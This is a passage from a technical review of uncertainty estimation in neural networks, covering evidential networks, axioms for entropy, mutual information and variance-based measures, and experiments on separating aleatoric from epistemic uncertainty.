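Much of the other work on evidential networks concerns the penalties. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) describes the usual practice as adding a heuristic penalty to an evidential loss to guide the uncertainty. Some penalties address a defect in training. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the slope of the regression loss shrinks to zero in regions of high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from the examples where its uncertainty is highest. An additional term restores the slope and lets the network learn from these examples, but the data still don't determine how wide its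 second-order distribution should be.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (December 2025) defends the original method's behaviour where evidence is low. It calls high uncertainty away from the training data an intentional design choice that follows from the flat Dirichlet prior and the penalty. That intent is fair and matches the requirement that uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs. But the penalty applies only to training examples, and the network's outputs elsewhere depend on how it generalises. In Shen and colleagues' two-dimensional test, belief matching, which has a similar penalty but uses neither unusual examples nor a density estimate, could not distinguish regions with data from regions without. The defence also does not address the requirement that Bengs and colleagues found violated, which concerns how uncertainty responds to more data in familiar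 regions.

Another line of work replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible family. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses a family that includes the Dirichlet distribution as a special case. Yoon and Kim generalise it further in *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) with a method called MoDEX. They compare classification to a trial in which each class has an advocate. All advocates start from the same evidence, and each adds weight to their own class, which gives one Dirichlet distribution per advocate. The network also outputs a plausibility for each advocate and averages the distributions using these plausibilities as weights.

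MoDEX measures epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of the class probabilities, which splits into disagreement between advocates and uncertainty within each advocate. An image that could be a ship or an aeroplane can produce confident but conflicting predictions from two advocates, while an unfamiliar image can make every advocate's prediction uncertain. A single Dirichlet distribution cannot represent confident disagreement because it has at most one peak inside the range of possible probabilities.

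Performance improves considerably. The table gives, in percent, test accuracy and the area under the precision–recall curve for separating normal images from photographs of house numbers. The last two columns are for a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have a hundredth as many examples as others.

| Method | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, detection | Unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy | Unbalanced CIFAR-10, detection |
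|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 45.9 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Flexible evidential network | 69.4 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| MoDEX | 75.9 | 77.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

These scores measure ranking, so they do not address Shen and colleagues' objection that a network can detect unusual inputs well without a meaningful width.

MoDEX's loss does not make the width depend on the amount of data. Its main term scores the averaged prediction, which does not determine the width, and two other terms pull the plausibilities and the advocates' extra weights towards the correct label. None of the three includes the number of training examples. Any fall in epistemic uncertainty on larger training sets would have to come from how the network generalises, and the loss would not guarantee that the uncertainty fell all the way to zero.

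## Doubts about entropy and mutual information as measures (2023 to 2025)

The criticism of evidential networks concerned how a network learns its second-order distribution. But even someone with the exact posterior usually has to reduce it to a single number to rank inputs or compare them with a threshold, and that number can still behave oddly. Researchers don't agree on which number to use. For evidential networks alone, Jürgens and colleagues list pseudo-counts, mutual information, variance and several rarer measures.

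The main criticism of entropy and mutual information came from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, published in conference proceedings in 2023. They accepted the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but doubted that its parts measure what users think they measure. To test this, they listed properties that any measure of uncertainty should have.

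### The axioms

Let Q be a second-order distribution and TU, AU and EU its total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A mean-preserving spread adds noise with an average of zero to every draw from Q, which widens the distribution without moving its mean. A location shift moves every draw by the same amount. The last column of the table shows whether entropy (for TU), average entropy (AU) and mutual information (EU) meet each requirement.

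| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | No uncertainty is negative | TU, AU, EU ≥ 0 | Met |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if Q puts all its weight on one list of probabilities θ | EU(δ_θ) = 0 | Met |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform distribution U | EU(Q) ≤ EU(U), TU(Q) ≤ TU(U) | TU meets it, EU fails |
| A3 | A mean-preserving spread Q′ does not lower EU or TU (weak version) or raises both (strict version) | EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) or EU(Q′) > EU(Q), same for TU | EU meets the strict version, TU only the weak one |
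| A4 | A location shift towards equal class probabilities does not lower AU or TU (weak) or raises both (strict) | AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q) or AU(Q′) > AU(Q), same for TU | TU meets it for two classes, AU can fail |
| A5 | A location shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | EU(Q′) = EU(Q) | Fails |

Two of these verdicts differ from the paper's. Wimmer and colleagues wrongly reported that mutual information violates A3. They reported no violation of A4, but a lopsided distribution produces one. For example, a distribution with a weight of 0.8 on a 0.33 chance of heads and 0.2 on a 0.93 chance has a mean of 0.45 and an average entropy of 0.805 bits. Moving both chances up by 0.05 brings the mean to exactly 0.5, yet the average entropy falls to 0.795 bits.

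### Two comparisons with a coin

The failure of A2 drew the most attention. Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. This is the flat prior again, with a total entropy of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.279 bits.

A second person knows that a coin has the same face on both sides but doesn't know which face. They give equal weight to "always heads" and "always tails", so their averaged prediction is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit, as for the first person. Each hypothesis has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is also 1 bit, the highest possible value. This person knows much more than the first but has over three times the epistemic uncertainty by this measure. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. They also find it strange that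 the total entropy is the same for both people.

Two equally likely hypotheses are enough to show that A5 fails. If the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the total entropy is 1 bit, each hypothesis has an entropy of 0.971 bits, and the mutual information is 0.029 bits. If the chance is either 0.1 or 0.3, the total entropy is 0.722 bits, the hypotheses have entropies of 0.469 and 0.881 bits, and the mutual information is 0.047 bits. The hypotheses are 0.2 apart in both cases, but epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, is 60% higher for the second pair.

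Wimmer and colleagues made this point with two uniform distributions, one from 0.3 to 0.7 and one from 0.45 to 0.85, and reported mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043. The second value is still larger, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

### Two axioms that conflict

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), four of whom had worked on the original paper, corrected the claim about A3 in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Mutual information passes because a mean-preserving spread leaves the averaged prediction unchanged, so total entropy stays the same, while average entropy falls because entropy is concave. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, so it rises. The original counterexample had compared two distributions with different means.

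This correction shows that no measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. A chance of heads θ can be drawn from the uniform belief about a coin, then replaced by 1 with probability θ and by 0 otherwise. The replacement equals θ on average, so this is a mean-preserving spread. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is the belief of the trick coin's owner. The strict version of A3 therefore requires more epistemic uncertainty for the trick coin than for the uniform belief, while A2 forbids it. Under the weak version of A3, the two beliefs would need to have equal epistemic uncertainty.

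### Proposed replacements

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argued that mutual information is flawed because it relies on the averaged prediction. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's prediction from the averaged one, so it treats the average as the truth. For the trick coin, the average is a fair coin, which the owner has already ruled out. Their measure instead averages the divergence over all pairs of models drawn from the posterior, treating the second model in each pair as the truth.

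The table compares mutual information with this measure and two others. "Variance" means the variance of the chance of heads, and "distance" means the average distance between that chance and the best single guess.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
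| Trick coin, 0 or 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

All four measures rank the trick coin above complete ignorance, so none of the replacements fixes the failure that started the debate. Schweighofer and colleagues defend this ranking because they think predictive uncertainty should depend on how much the possible models' predictions differ, not on how many models are possible.

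#### Pairwise divergence

The pairwise measure can distinguish beliefs that mutual information treats as equal. A choice between 0.2 and 0.8 has a mutual information of 0.278 bits, almost the same as complete ignorance, but its pairwise divergence is 0.600 bits instead of 0.721. (Any single number will assign the same value to some pair of different beliefs, so this advantage is limited.)

A drawback of this measure is that it has no upper limit. Networks don't output probabilities of exactly zero, but very small ones can dominate the result. If one member of an ensemble gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it one in a million, the pairwise divergence is 2.5 bits. Changing one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the divergence, although the two probabilities are the same for most purposes. The mutual information is 0.311 bits in both cases. Gillis and Trappenberg describe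 a bounded version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, for two equally likely hypotheses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them equals the mutual information, so this version also violates A5.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested their measure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For dropout, the AUROC for detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects rose from 0.682 with mutual information to 0.720 with their measure. For an ensemble of ten different architectures it hardly changed (0.717 and 0.718), and on deliberately difficult photographs the new measure did slightly worse (0.880 against 0.890). The largest gain was in detecting wrong predictions with an ensemble of ten output layers on one shared network, where the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.824. Total entropy scored higher on the same task, at 0.910.

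#### Variance

Sale and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty in classification by variance, computed for each class and summed. The uncertainty about one class splits into an aleatoric part, the average of θ(1 − θ), and an epistemic part, the variance of θ. This measure passes A5, as the table shows.

They offer proofs that their measures satisfy every axiom except A2, which they call hard to satisfy and controversial. A2 cannot hold together with the strict version of A3, which they claim to meet. That claim is too strong, because their proof covers only the epistemic part. The total variance for a class is m(1 − m), where m is the averaged prediction, so it is 0.25 for both the ignorant person and the trick coin's owner. Wimmer and colleagues had criticised entropy for the same behaviour.

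Users can examine the classes one at a time, which is useful in practice. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the members of an ensemble may give similar probabilities for a 4 but very different ones for a 2 and a 6, which suggests collecting more examples of 2 and 6. In a medical application, users can also give more weight to a class whose treatment is expensive.

#### Distance

A separate paper with the same main title, by Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), defines each kind of uncertainty as the distance from Q to the nearest distribution without that kind. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to move. For a coin, epistemic uncertainty is the average distance between the chance of heads and its median.

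This paper also revised the axioms. They now require epistemic uncertainty to be highest for beliefs like the trick coin owner's, but still require total uncertainty to be highest for the uniform distribution. Sale and colleagues prove that their measures satisfy all nine revised axioms, partly because the revised axiom about spreads no longer covers total uncertainty. Their measure of total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest averaged class probability, so it too depends only on the average.

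The distance-based measures have three further costs:

- The parts need not add up. For a chance of 0.1 or 0.3, the total is 0.2, the aleatoric part is also 0.2 and the epistemic part is 0.1.
- Some spreads go unnoticed. A choice between 0.2 and 0.8 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.3. Splitting the 0.2 evenly into 0.1 and 0.3 makes the belief more dispersed, but the value stays at 0.3.
- Mutual information for a Dirichlet distribution has a formula, whereas the distance-based epistemic part requires solving an optimisation problem for every prediction.

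#### Proper scoring rules

Entropy and variance turn out to be two cases of one construction. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error, and let L(p) be the average loss of a forecaster who knows that the true probabilities are p. Then

epistemic uncertainty = L(averaged prediction) − average of L over the single predictions

This is the extra loss from not knowing which model is right. Under log loss it equals mutual information, and under squared error it equals the variance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that both are versions of the law of total variance, which splits a variance into an average within groups and a variance between them. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the approach to generators of images, audio and text, which return samples instead of probabilities.

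This generality means that the user has to choose a loss, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Under log loss, the pair 0.1 and 0.3 is more uncertain than 0.4 and 0.6. Under squared error they tie. A third option, which *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) includes in its own family of measures, counts only whether the most probable class is correct. With that loss, 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1, while 0.1 and 0.3 have none, since the best guess is tails under both hypotheses. A5 is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to minimize squared error, but not for someone who only wants to avoid wrong guesses.

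### Numerical outcomes

The uncertainty of a numerical prediction has no natural upper limit, because an error bar can always be wider. In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) adapted the axioms to this setting and compared the two usual families of measures, those based on entropy and those based on variance.

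Entropy fails A0. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, it is log₂ s + 2.05 bits, which is negative whenever s is below 0.24. It also depends on the units. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has an entropy of −1.27 bits if the data are in metres and 5.37 bits if they are in centimetres. Mutual information doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel out.

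Variance has a different weakness because its epistemic part depends only on the members' predicted means. If two members both predict 10 but assume noise variances of 1 and 9, the epistemic variance is zero even though they disagree about how noisy the outcome is. Mutual information reflects this disagreement, but it also falls when the noise rises. If two members predict 10 and 14, mutual information is about 0.9 bits with a noise variance of 1 and about 0.03 bits with a noise variance of 100. The epistemic variance is 4 in both cases.

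One of the entropy formulas in the 2025 paper can give a value higher than the mutual information. Bülte and colleagues compare each ensemble member with a normal distribution that has the members' average mean and average variance, but the ensemble's averaged prediction is not such a distribution and may have several peaks. For two equally likely members that predict 10 and 14 with a noise variance of 1, the formula gives 2.9 bits, but the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

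Later work on regression has mostly proposed new measures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives them from the continuous ranked probability score, a common loss in weather forecasting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel scores, a family of losses based on a chosen measure of similarity between outcomes, called the kernel. The choice of kernel determines, for example, how strongly the measured uncertainty responds to extreme outcomes. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) starts from the regions where a predicted distribution is densest.

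### The case for mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues mention in a footnote that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the entropy decomposition in 2011 for active learning, where mutual information is the expected information that one new label provides about the parameters. Both odd coin results are correct for this purpose.

One flip of the trick coin reveals which face is on both sides, so it provides the full 1 bit. If the chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, one flip provides only 0.279 bits, so someone allowed a single flip should choose the trick coin.

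The higher mutual information for the pair 0.1 and 0.3 is also justified. With 0.4 and 0.6, either result of a flip moves the probabilities of the two hypotheses from 50% each to 60% and 40%. With 0.1 and 0.3, heads moves them to 25% and 75%, while tails, which is more common, moves them only to 56% and 44%. The average gain is larger because outcomes are less noisy when the chance of heads is near 0 or 1, and a rare result can be very informative. Variance is the same for both pairs, so it would not help choose between them.

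The ignorant person does have more to learn in the long run. If every chance of heads was equally plausible at the start, seven flips provide 1.03 bits on average, and further flips keep adding information without limit. The trick coin never provides more than 1 bit. The intuition behind A2 is therefore sound about the total amount to learn. The usual mutual information instead measures how much information the next label would provide, which is what a program needs when it chooses one example at a time. The total is closer to what a user needs to know when estimating how much more data a project requires.

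Mutual information, the variance and the distance-based measure all fall on average as data arrive, so the requirement that uncertainty should not grow with more data cannot show which of them is better.

### Whether the axioms bind a rational learner

A rational learner could not satisfy A2 and the strict version of A3 together, so the full list cannot describe rational belief. Some of the axioms are close to definitions, such as the rule that certainty about the model means zero epistemic uncertainty, while others express a preference. A Bayesian decision-maker needs only the posterior and the losses from different errors, and those losses already determine how much knowing the right model would be worth. This calculation does not treat the uniform distribution as special.

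A2 reflects an older idea of ignorance. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as a property of the posterior that increases as the posterior becomes less concentrated. The entropy of the second-order distribution itself follows this idea. It is highest for the uniform distribution and doesn't change under location shifts. Jürgens and colleagues knew of only one recent paper that used it. However, it violates other axioms. It assigns minus infinity instead of zero to complete certainty, and it assigns the same value to the trick coin.

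This measure also depends on the scale. Someone who knows nothing about the chance of heads also knows nothing about the chance of two heads in a row, which is its square. The second chance has a 50% probability of being above 0.25 if the first is uniformly distributed, but a 75% probability if the second is. The two cannot both be uniform, so calling the uniform distribution "complete ignorance" requires a reason to prefer one scale.

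Wimmer and colleagues also acknowledge that some scholars reject probability as a description of ignorance, because a uniform distribution can mean either that a person knows nothing or that the person knows all possibilities to be equally probable. One alternative is the credal set, a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. Wimmer and colleagues add that measuring and splitting uncertainty isn't necessarily easier with such tools.

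They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. If total and epistemic uncertainty have the same maximum, and both reach it before any data arrive, then aleatoric uncertainty must start at zero, even for a noisy problem. They suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as at best a lower bound on the real noise.

In practice, the choice of measure may matter less than the method used to produce the network's distribution. Sale and colleagues compared variance with mutual information in four tests of how well five-member ensembles detect unusual images, and the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.013. Wimmer and colleagues compared methods using mutual information. After training on 1% of the MNIST digits, a ten-member deep ensemble averaged 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a Laplace approximation averaged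 0.766.

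## Estimates of noise and of ignorance that move together (2017 to 2026)

Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts is useful only if each part responds to its own cause. More training data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one roughly unchanged, while noisier labels should raise the aleatoric one. An influential 2017 experiment appeared to show this behavior in image networks, but later tests on more methods and data sets found that the two estimates often change together.

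### The data-fraction test

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph and to label every pixel of a street scene. They estimated epistemic uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, and aleatoric uncertainty using an extra network output that predicted the noise at each pixel. The depth loss divides the prediction error by the predicted noise and adds a penalty that grows with the predicted noise, so predicting high noise lowers the loss only where errors are large.

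They trained models on a quarter, half and all of the data, then tested them on images from the same source and on unrelated indoor scenes.

| Training data | Test images | Depth, aleatoric variance | Depth, epistemic variance | Labels, aleatoric entropy | Labels, epistemic variance (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same source | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same source | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
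| All | Same source | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Kendall and Gal concluded that more data can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, and that unfamiliar images raise epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. The results for training and test images from the same source broadly support the first conclusion. With more training data, the epistemic estimate fell by 64% for depth and 31% for labels, while the aleatoric estimate for depth varied by only about 7%. But the aleatoric estimate for labels rose by almost 50% when the share of the data used for training went from a quarter to a half, and then fell back. The indoor results contradict the second conclusion, because aleatoric entropy more than doubled on those images.

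The full training sets contained only 400 and 367 images. The dropout rate was fixed at 0.2, but the falling epistemic estimate does not contradict the duplicate-data lemma, because the 400 images are not the same 100 repeated four times, and training on the smaller set ends at different weights. Kendall and Gal also found that when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty at a time, the two estimates ranked pixels almost identically. They suggested that each estimate compensates when the other is missing.

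Their definition of epistemic uncertainty, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", became standard. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls it the field's most-cited definitional sentence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) adopted the same criterion.

### Retraining on 1% to 100% of the data

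*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a camera system to explain why estimates of noise and of ignorance must be separate as well as sensible. If the system can't identify an unfamiliar but clearly visible object, a human may be able to help. If something blocks the view, the system needs another photograph.

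They set consistency and orthogonality requirements. An estimate is consistent if it follows the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure. It is orthogonal if it doesn't also follow the other kind, provided the two kinds don't vary together. Consistency alone isn't enough, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would pass as an estimate of either.

Nobody can observe the true amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so de Jong and colleagues manipulated them through the training data and used the change in error rate as a stand-in. In one experiment they retrained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other they randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, which should change only aleatoric uncertainty. They used CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), chemical measurements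 of wines, and brain signals from people imagining movements.

They tested dropout, ten-member deep ensembles, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of whole units) and Flipout (a variational method). They split each method's uncertainty in two ways, with the entropy decomposition and with a noise output like Kendall and Gal's. The table shows how the estimates correlated with the error rate on CIFAR-10 as the amount of data changed. The aleatoric columns should be near 0 and the epistemic ones near 1. A negative value means the estimate rose as data increased and errors fell.

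| Method | Entropy split, aleatoric | Entropy split, epistemic | Noise output, aleatoric | Noise output, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.88 | 0.99 | −0.85 | 0.13 |
| DropConnect | −0.73 | 0.92 | −0.70 | 0.78 |
| Flipout | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.90 | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.11 |

De Jong and colleagues write that aleatoric estimates rose with more data for all models, but this overlooks Flipout. The aleatoric estimate rose in 26 of 32 combinations across the four data sets. An estimate may drift on a single data set even under exact Bayesian inference, but such a consistent rise is hard to justify. This is especially true on CIFAR-10, where most photographs are unambiguous and the estimate should have settled at a low value.

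The epistemic estimate tended to rise with more data in five combinations. Four used the noise output, including dropout on the brain signals (a correlation of −0.87), and the fifth used DropConnect with the entropy split, also on the brain signals (−0.89).

Swapping labels raised the aleatoric estimates, as it should, but it also raised the epistemic ones. The correlation between the two was at least 0.72 for every method with a noise output. The entropy split gave lower correlations on CIFAR-10, from 0.27 to 0.49, but its correlations on the brain signals exceeded 0.9.

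It is debatable whether epistemic uncertainty should be unaffected by label noise. In the earlier Bayesian linear regression with ten parameters and 90 data points, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the average epistemic variance from 0.11 to 0.43, because noisier observations provide less information about the weights. But for a typical input, the mutual information barely changes, from 0.075 to 0.073 bits, because the epistemic variance and the noise variance grow by nearly the same factor. The requirement is therefore reasonable for mutual information but mistaken for variance, which may explain part of the noise output's poor results.

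The study's overall score averages the deviations from the four ideal correlations. De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles with the entropy split the best method, although Flipout had a lower average error (0.363 against 0.434). On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch gave a nearly ideal epistemic estimate, with a correlation of 0.015 with label noise. However, the absolute correlation between its aleatoric estimate and the errors caused by a lack of data was 0.947.

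### Two estimates from one set of predictions

Both estimates come from the same predictions, so a fault in the predictions affects both. Suppose human examiners split 70 to 30 over a photograph, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.881 bits. The table shows the entropy decomposition for a two-member ensemble at different stages.

| Ensemble | Probability of class 1, per member | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
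|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Overfitted to a few examples | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| Well trained on plenty of data | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 |

The barely trained ensemble has learned nothing about the photograph, yet the decomposition counts all of its uncertainty as noise. Its predictions are identical to those of an ensemble trained on millions of examples that has correctly learned that the outcome is a fair coin flip, so no formula that uses only these predictions can distinguish the two. Overfitting has the opposite effect. Members that memorise their few labels make confident predictions, and the real noise nearly disappears from the aleatoric estimate.

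The aleatoric estimate therefore falls as data accumulate if the networks were underfitted at first, and rises if they were overfitted. De Jong and colleagues saw both. In their main experiments, they trained for more passes on smaller datasets to prevent underfitting. This probably encouraged memorisation, which would explain why the aleatoric estimates usually rose with more data. On a toy problem with the number of passes fixed at 100, networks trained on few examples learned too simple a boundary and had higher aleatoric estimates.

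Pretraining also reversed the effect of more data on the aleatoric estimate. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the estimate now fell with more data, and its correlation with the error rate was above 0.9 instead of −0.90. The epistemic estimate was very small throughout, perhaps because all three copies started from the same weights.

Long training doesn't necessarily help, as Young shows with an example in which a coin flip sets a hidden switch. The task is to predict the label at input B, where the switch determines whether class 1 has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. All the data come from input A, where the switch has no effect. Given these data, the correct mutual information is 0.531 bits, because half the ensemble should predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

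Young trained eight small networks on many simulated versions of this problem. Predicting 0.5 gives the lowest log loss, so all eight learned to do that. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network's prediction was as good as possible, but the ensemble had lost almost all the disagreement meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. This result depends on training across many simulated problems, and Young separately discusses ordinary ensembles trained on one data set. When the members of such an ensemble are linear models with more parameters than data points, their disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the user chooses.

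### A benchmark of 19 methods

De Jong and colleagues compared averages over whole test sets. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had compared the two estimates image by image. They reimplemented 19 methods, 12 of which produce a second-order distribution that the entropy decomposition can split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which would be 1 if both put the images in the same order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 for these 12 methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for 11 of them.

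Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part by comparing models' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a plain network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's hidden representation lies from those of the training classes.

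De Jong and colleagues correctly point out that a correlation between estimates doesn't prove a failure, since accurate estimates must correlate if the true uncertainties do. But they model a good estimate as the true uncertainty plus independent error, and such errors can only weaken the correlation. If the estimates were good in this sense, correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 would require the true uncertainties to be at least as strongly correlated. The benchmark's figure of 0.45 suggests they are not, though it is only an estimate. A better objection is that the ImageNet networks were pretrained, and pretraining made the separation worse in de Jong and colleagues' experiment.

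Mucsányi and colleagues also tested which method was best for each purpose. For each method, they used the way of turning its predictions into a single number that gave the best results.

| Task on ImageNet | Best method | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted photographs | Mahalanobis distance | Tuned on corruptions of the same strength; the lead vanished at the next level |
| Predicting disagreement among annotators | No clear winner | Almost all rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46 |
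| Detecting wrong classifications | Evidential networks | The lead vanished when classification accuracy was similar |
| Declining to classify the least certain images | Deep ensemble | Most methods were almost equally good |
| Stating calibrated probabilities | Laplace approximation | Used extra validation data |

The supposedly epistemic part of a decomposition was often not the best at detecting corrupted photographs. De Jong and colleagues found something similar when they left one class out of training and then tried to detect it. Averaged over the four data sets, the deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.743 and its epistemic estimate 0.741, although they had expected the aleatoric estimate to do no better than guessing.

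Results on small images did not reliably predict results on large ones. For nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5.

### Bias that counts as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that the usual estimators leave out parts of epistemic uncertainty. Their paper, *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, had an earlier version in 2025 titled *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*. They start from the standard division of a model's expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of models trained on many different data sets. Variance is the scatter of predictions around that average, caused partly by the choice of data set and partly by randomness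 in training.

Suppose the true mean outcome at some input is 10 and the noise variance is 1. Weight decay makes the fitted curve too smooth, so networks predict about 12 there, whatever their random start. A network with a noise output learns the noise from the gaps between its predictions and the observed outcomes, so the expected value of that output is

noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

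which here is 1 + 4 = 5. If the members of an ensemble all predict close to 12, with a variance of 0.1, the epistemic estimate is 0.1. A user would conclude that the outcome is very noisy and that there is little left to learn, but a better model would remove four fifths of the supposed noise.

The ensemble also misses part of the variance. Suppose its average prediction would have a variance of 0.5 across new data sets of the same size. The members' disagreement doesn't include this variance because they all share one data set.

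Jiménez and colleagues tested the argument on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is little noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points, the full variance averaged 0.041, but a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.007. With 500 points, the values were 0.013 and 0.004. On the left, the ensemble fitted the oscillations badly and kept overestimating the noise as the data grew.

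The missing data-set variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Jiménez and colleagues found that randomness in training contributed more to the variance than the choice of data set at almost every input. An ensemble that fully captured the variance from training should therefore have given at least about 0.02 with 100 points.

They also write that every method they tested underestimated the full variance, but their results include large overestimates. With 100 points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 2.1 and a Laplace approximation gave 4.2. They say this happened because these methods had not learned the function. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore unsafe for such methods.

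The word "fundamentally" in the title is also too strong, at least for exact Bayesian inference. In the earlier one-unit example, with prior and noise variances of 1 and N observations, the Bayesian estimate has a variance of N/(N + 1)² over repeated data sets. Its squared bias, averaged over the prior, is 1/(N + 1)². Their sum, 1/(N + 1), is exactly the posterior variance, so the posterior accounts for bias. Osband and colleagues' prior functions supply the squared-bias term that an ensemble otherwise lacks. But this works only if the truth resembles a typical draw from the prior, and for a large network nobody knows whether it does.

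### More quantities than names

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to describe. "Aleatoric uncertainty" alone can refer to

- the randomness in the process that generates the training data,
- the randomness in the data that serve for evaluation,
- the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or
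- the average entropy of the members' current predictions.

These coincide only in special cases. Take the earlier coin with a flat prior, whose estimates before any flips were 0.721 bits (aleatoric) and 0.279 bits (epistemic). If the coin always lands heads, unlimited flips would lower the total entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the correct values are 0 bits aleatoric and 1 bit epistemic. Both estimates are wrong by 0.721 bits, even though the Bayesian calculation is exact. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the entanglement in experiments as this kind of error. In their view, the two formulas estimate the values that unlimited data would give, and these estimates can be far off when there is little data.

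They propose to start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after a given amount of new data. This definition works for any learning method, including those without a posterior, but it requires the user to specify how the new data will be collected. Computing the reducible part is hard because it requires predicting the new data, usually with the same model whose uncertainty is in question.

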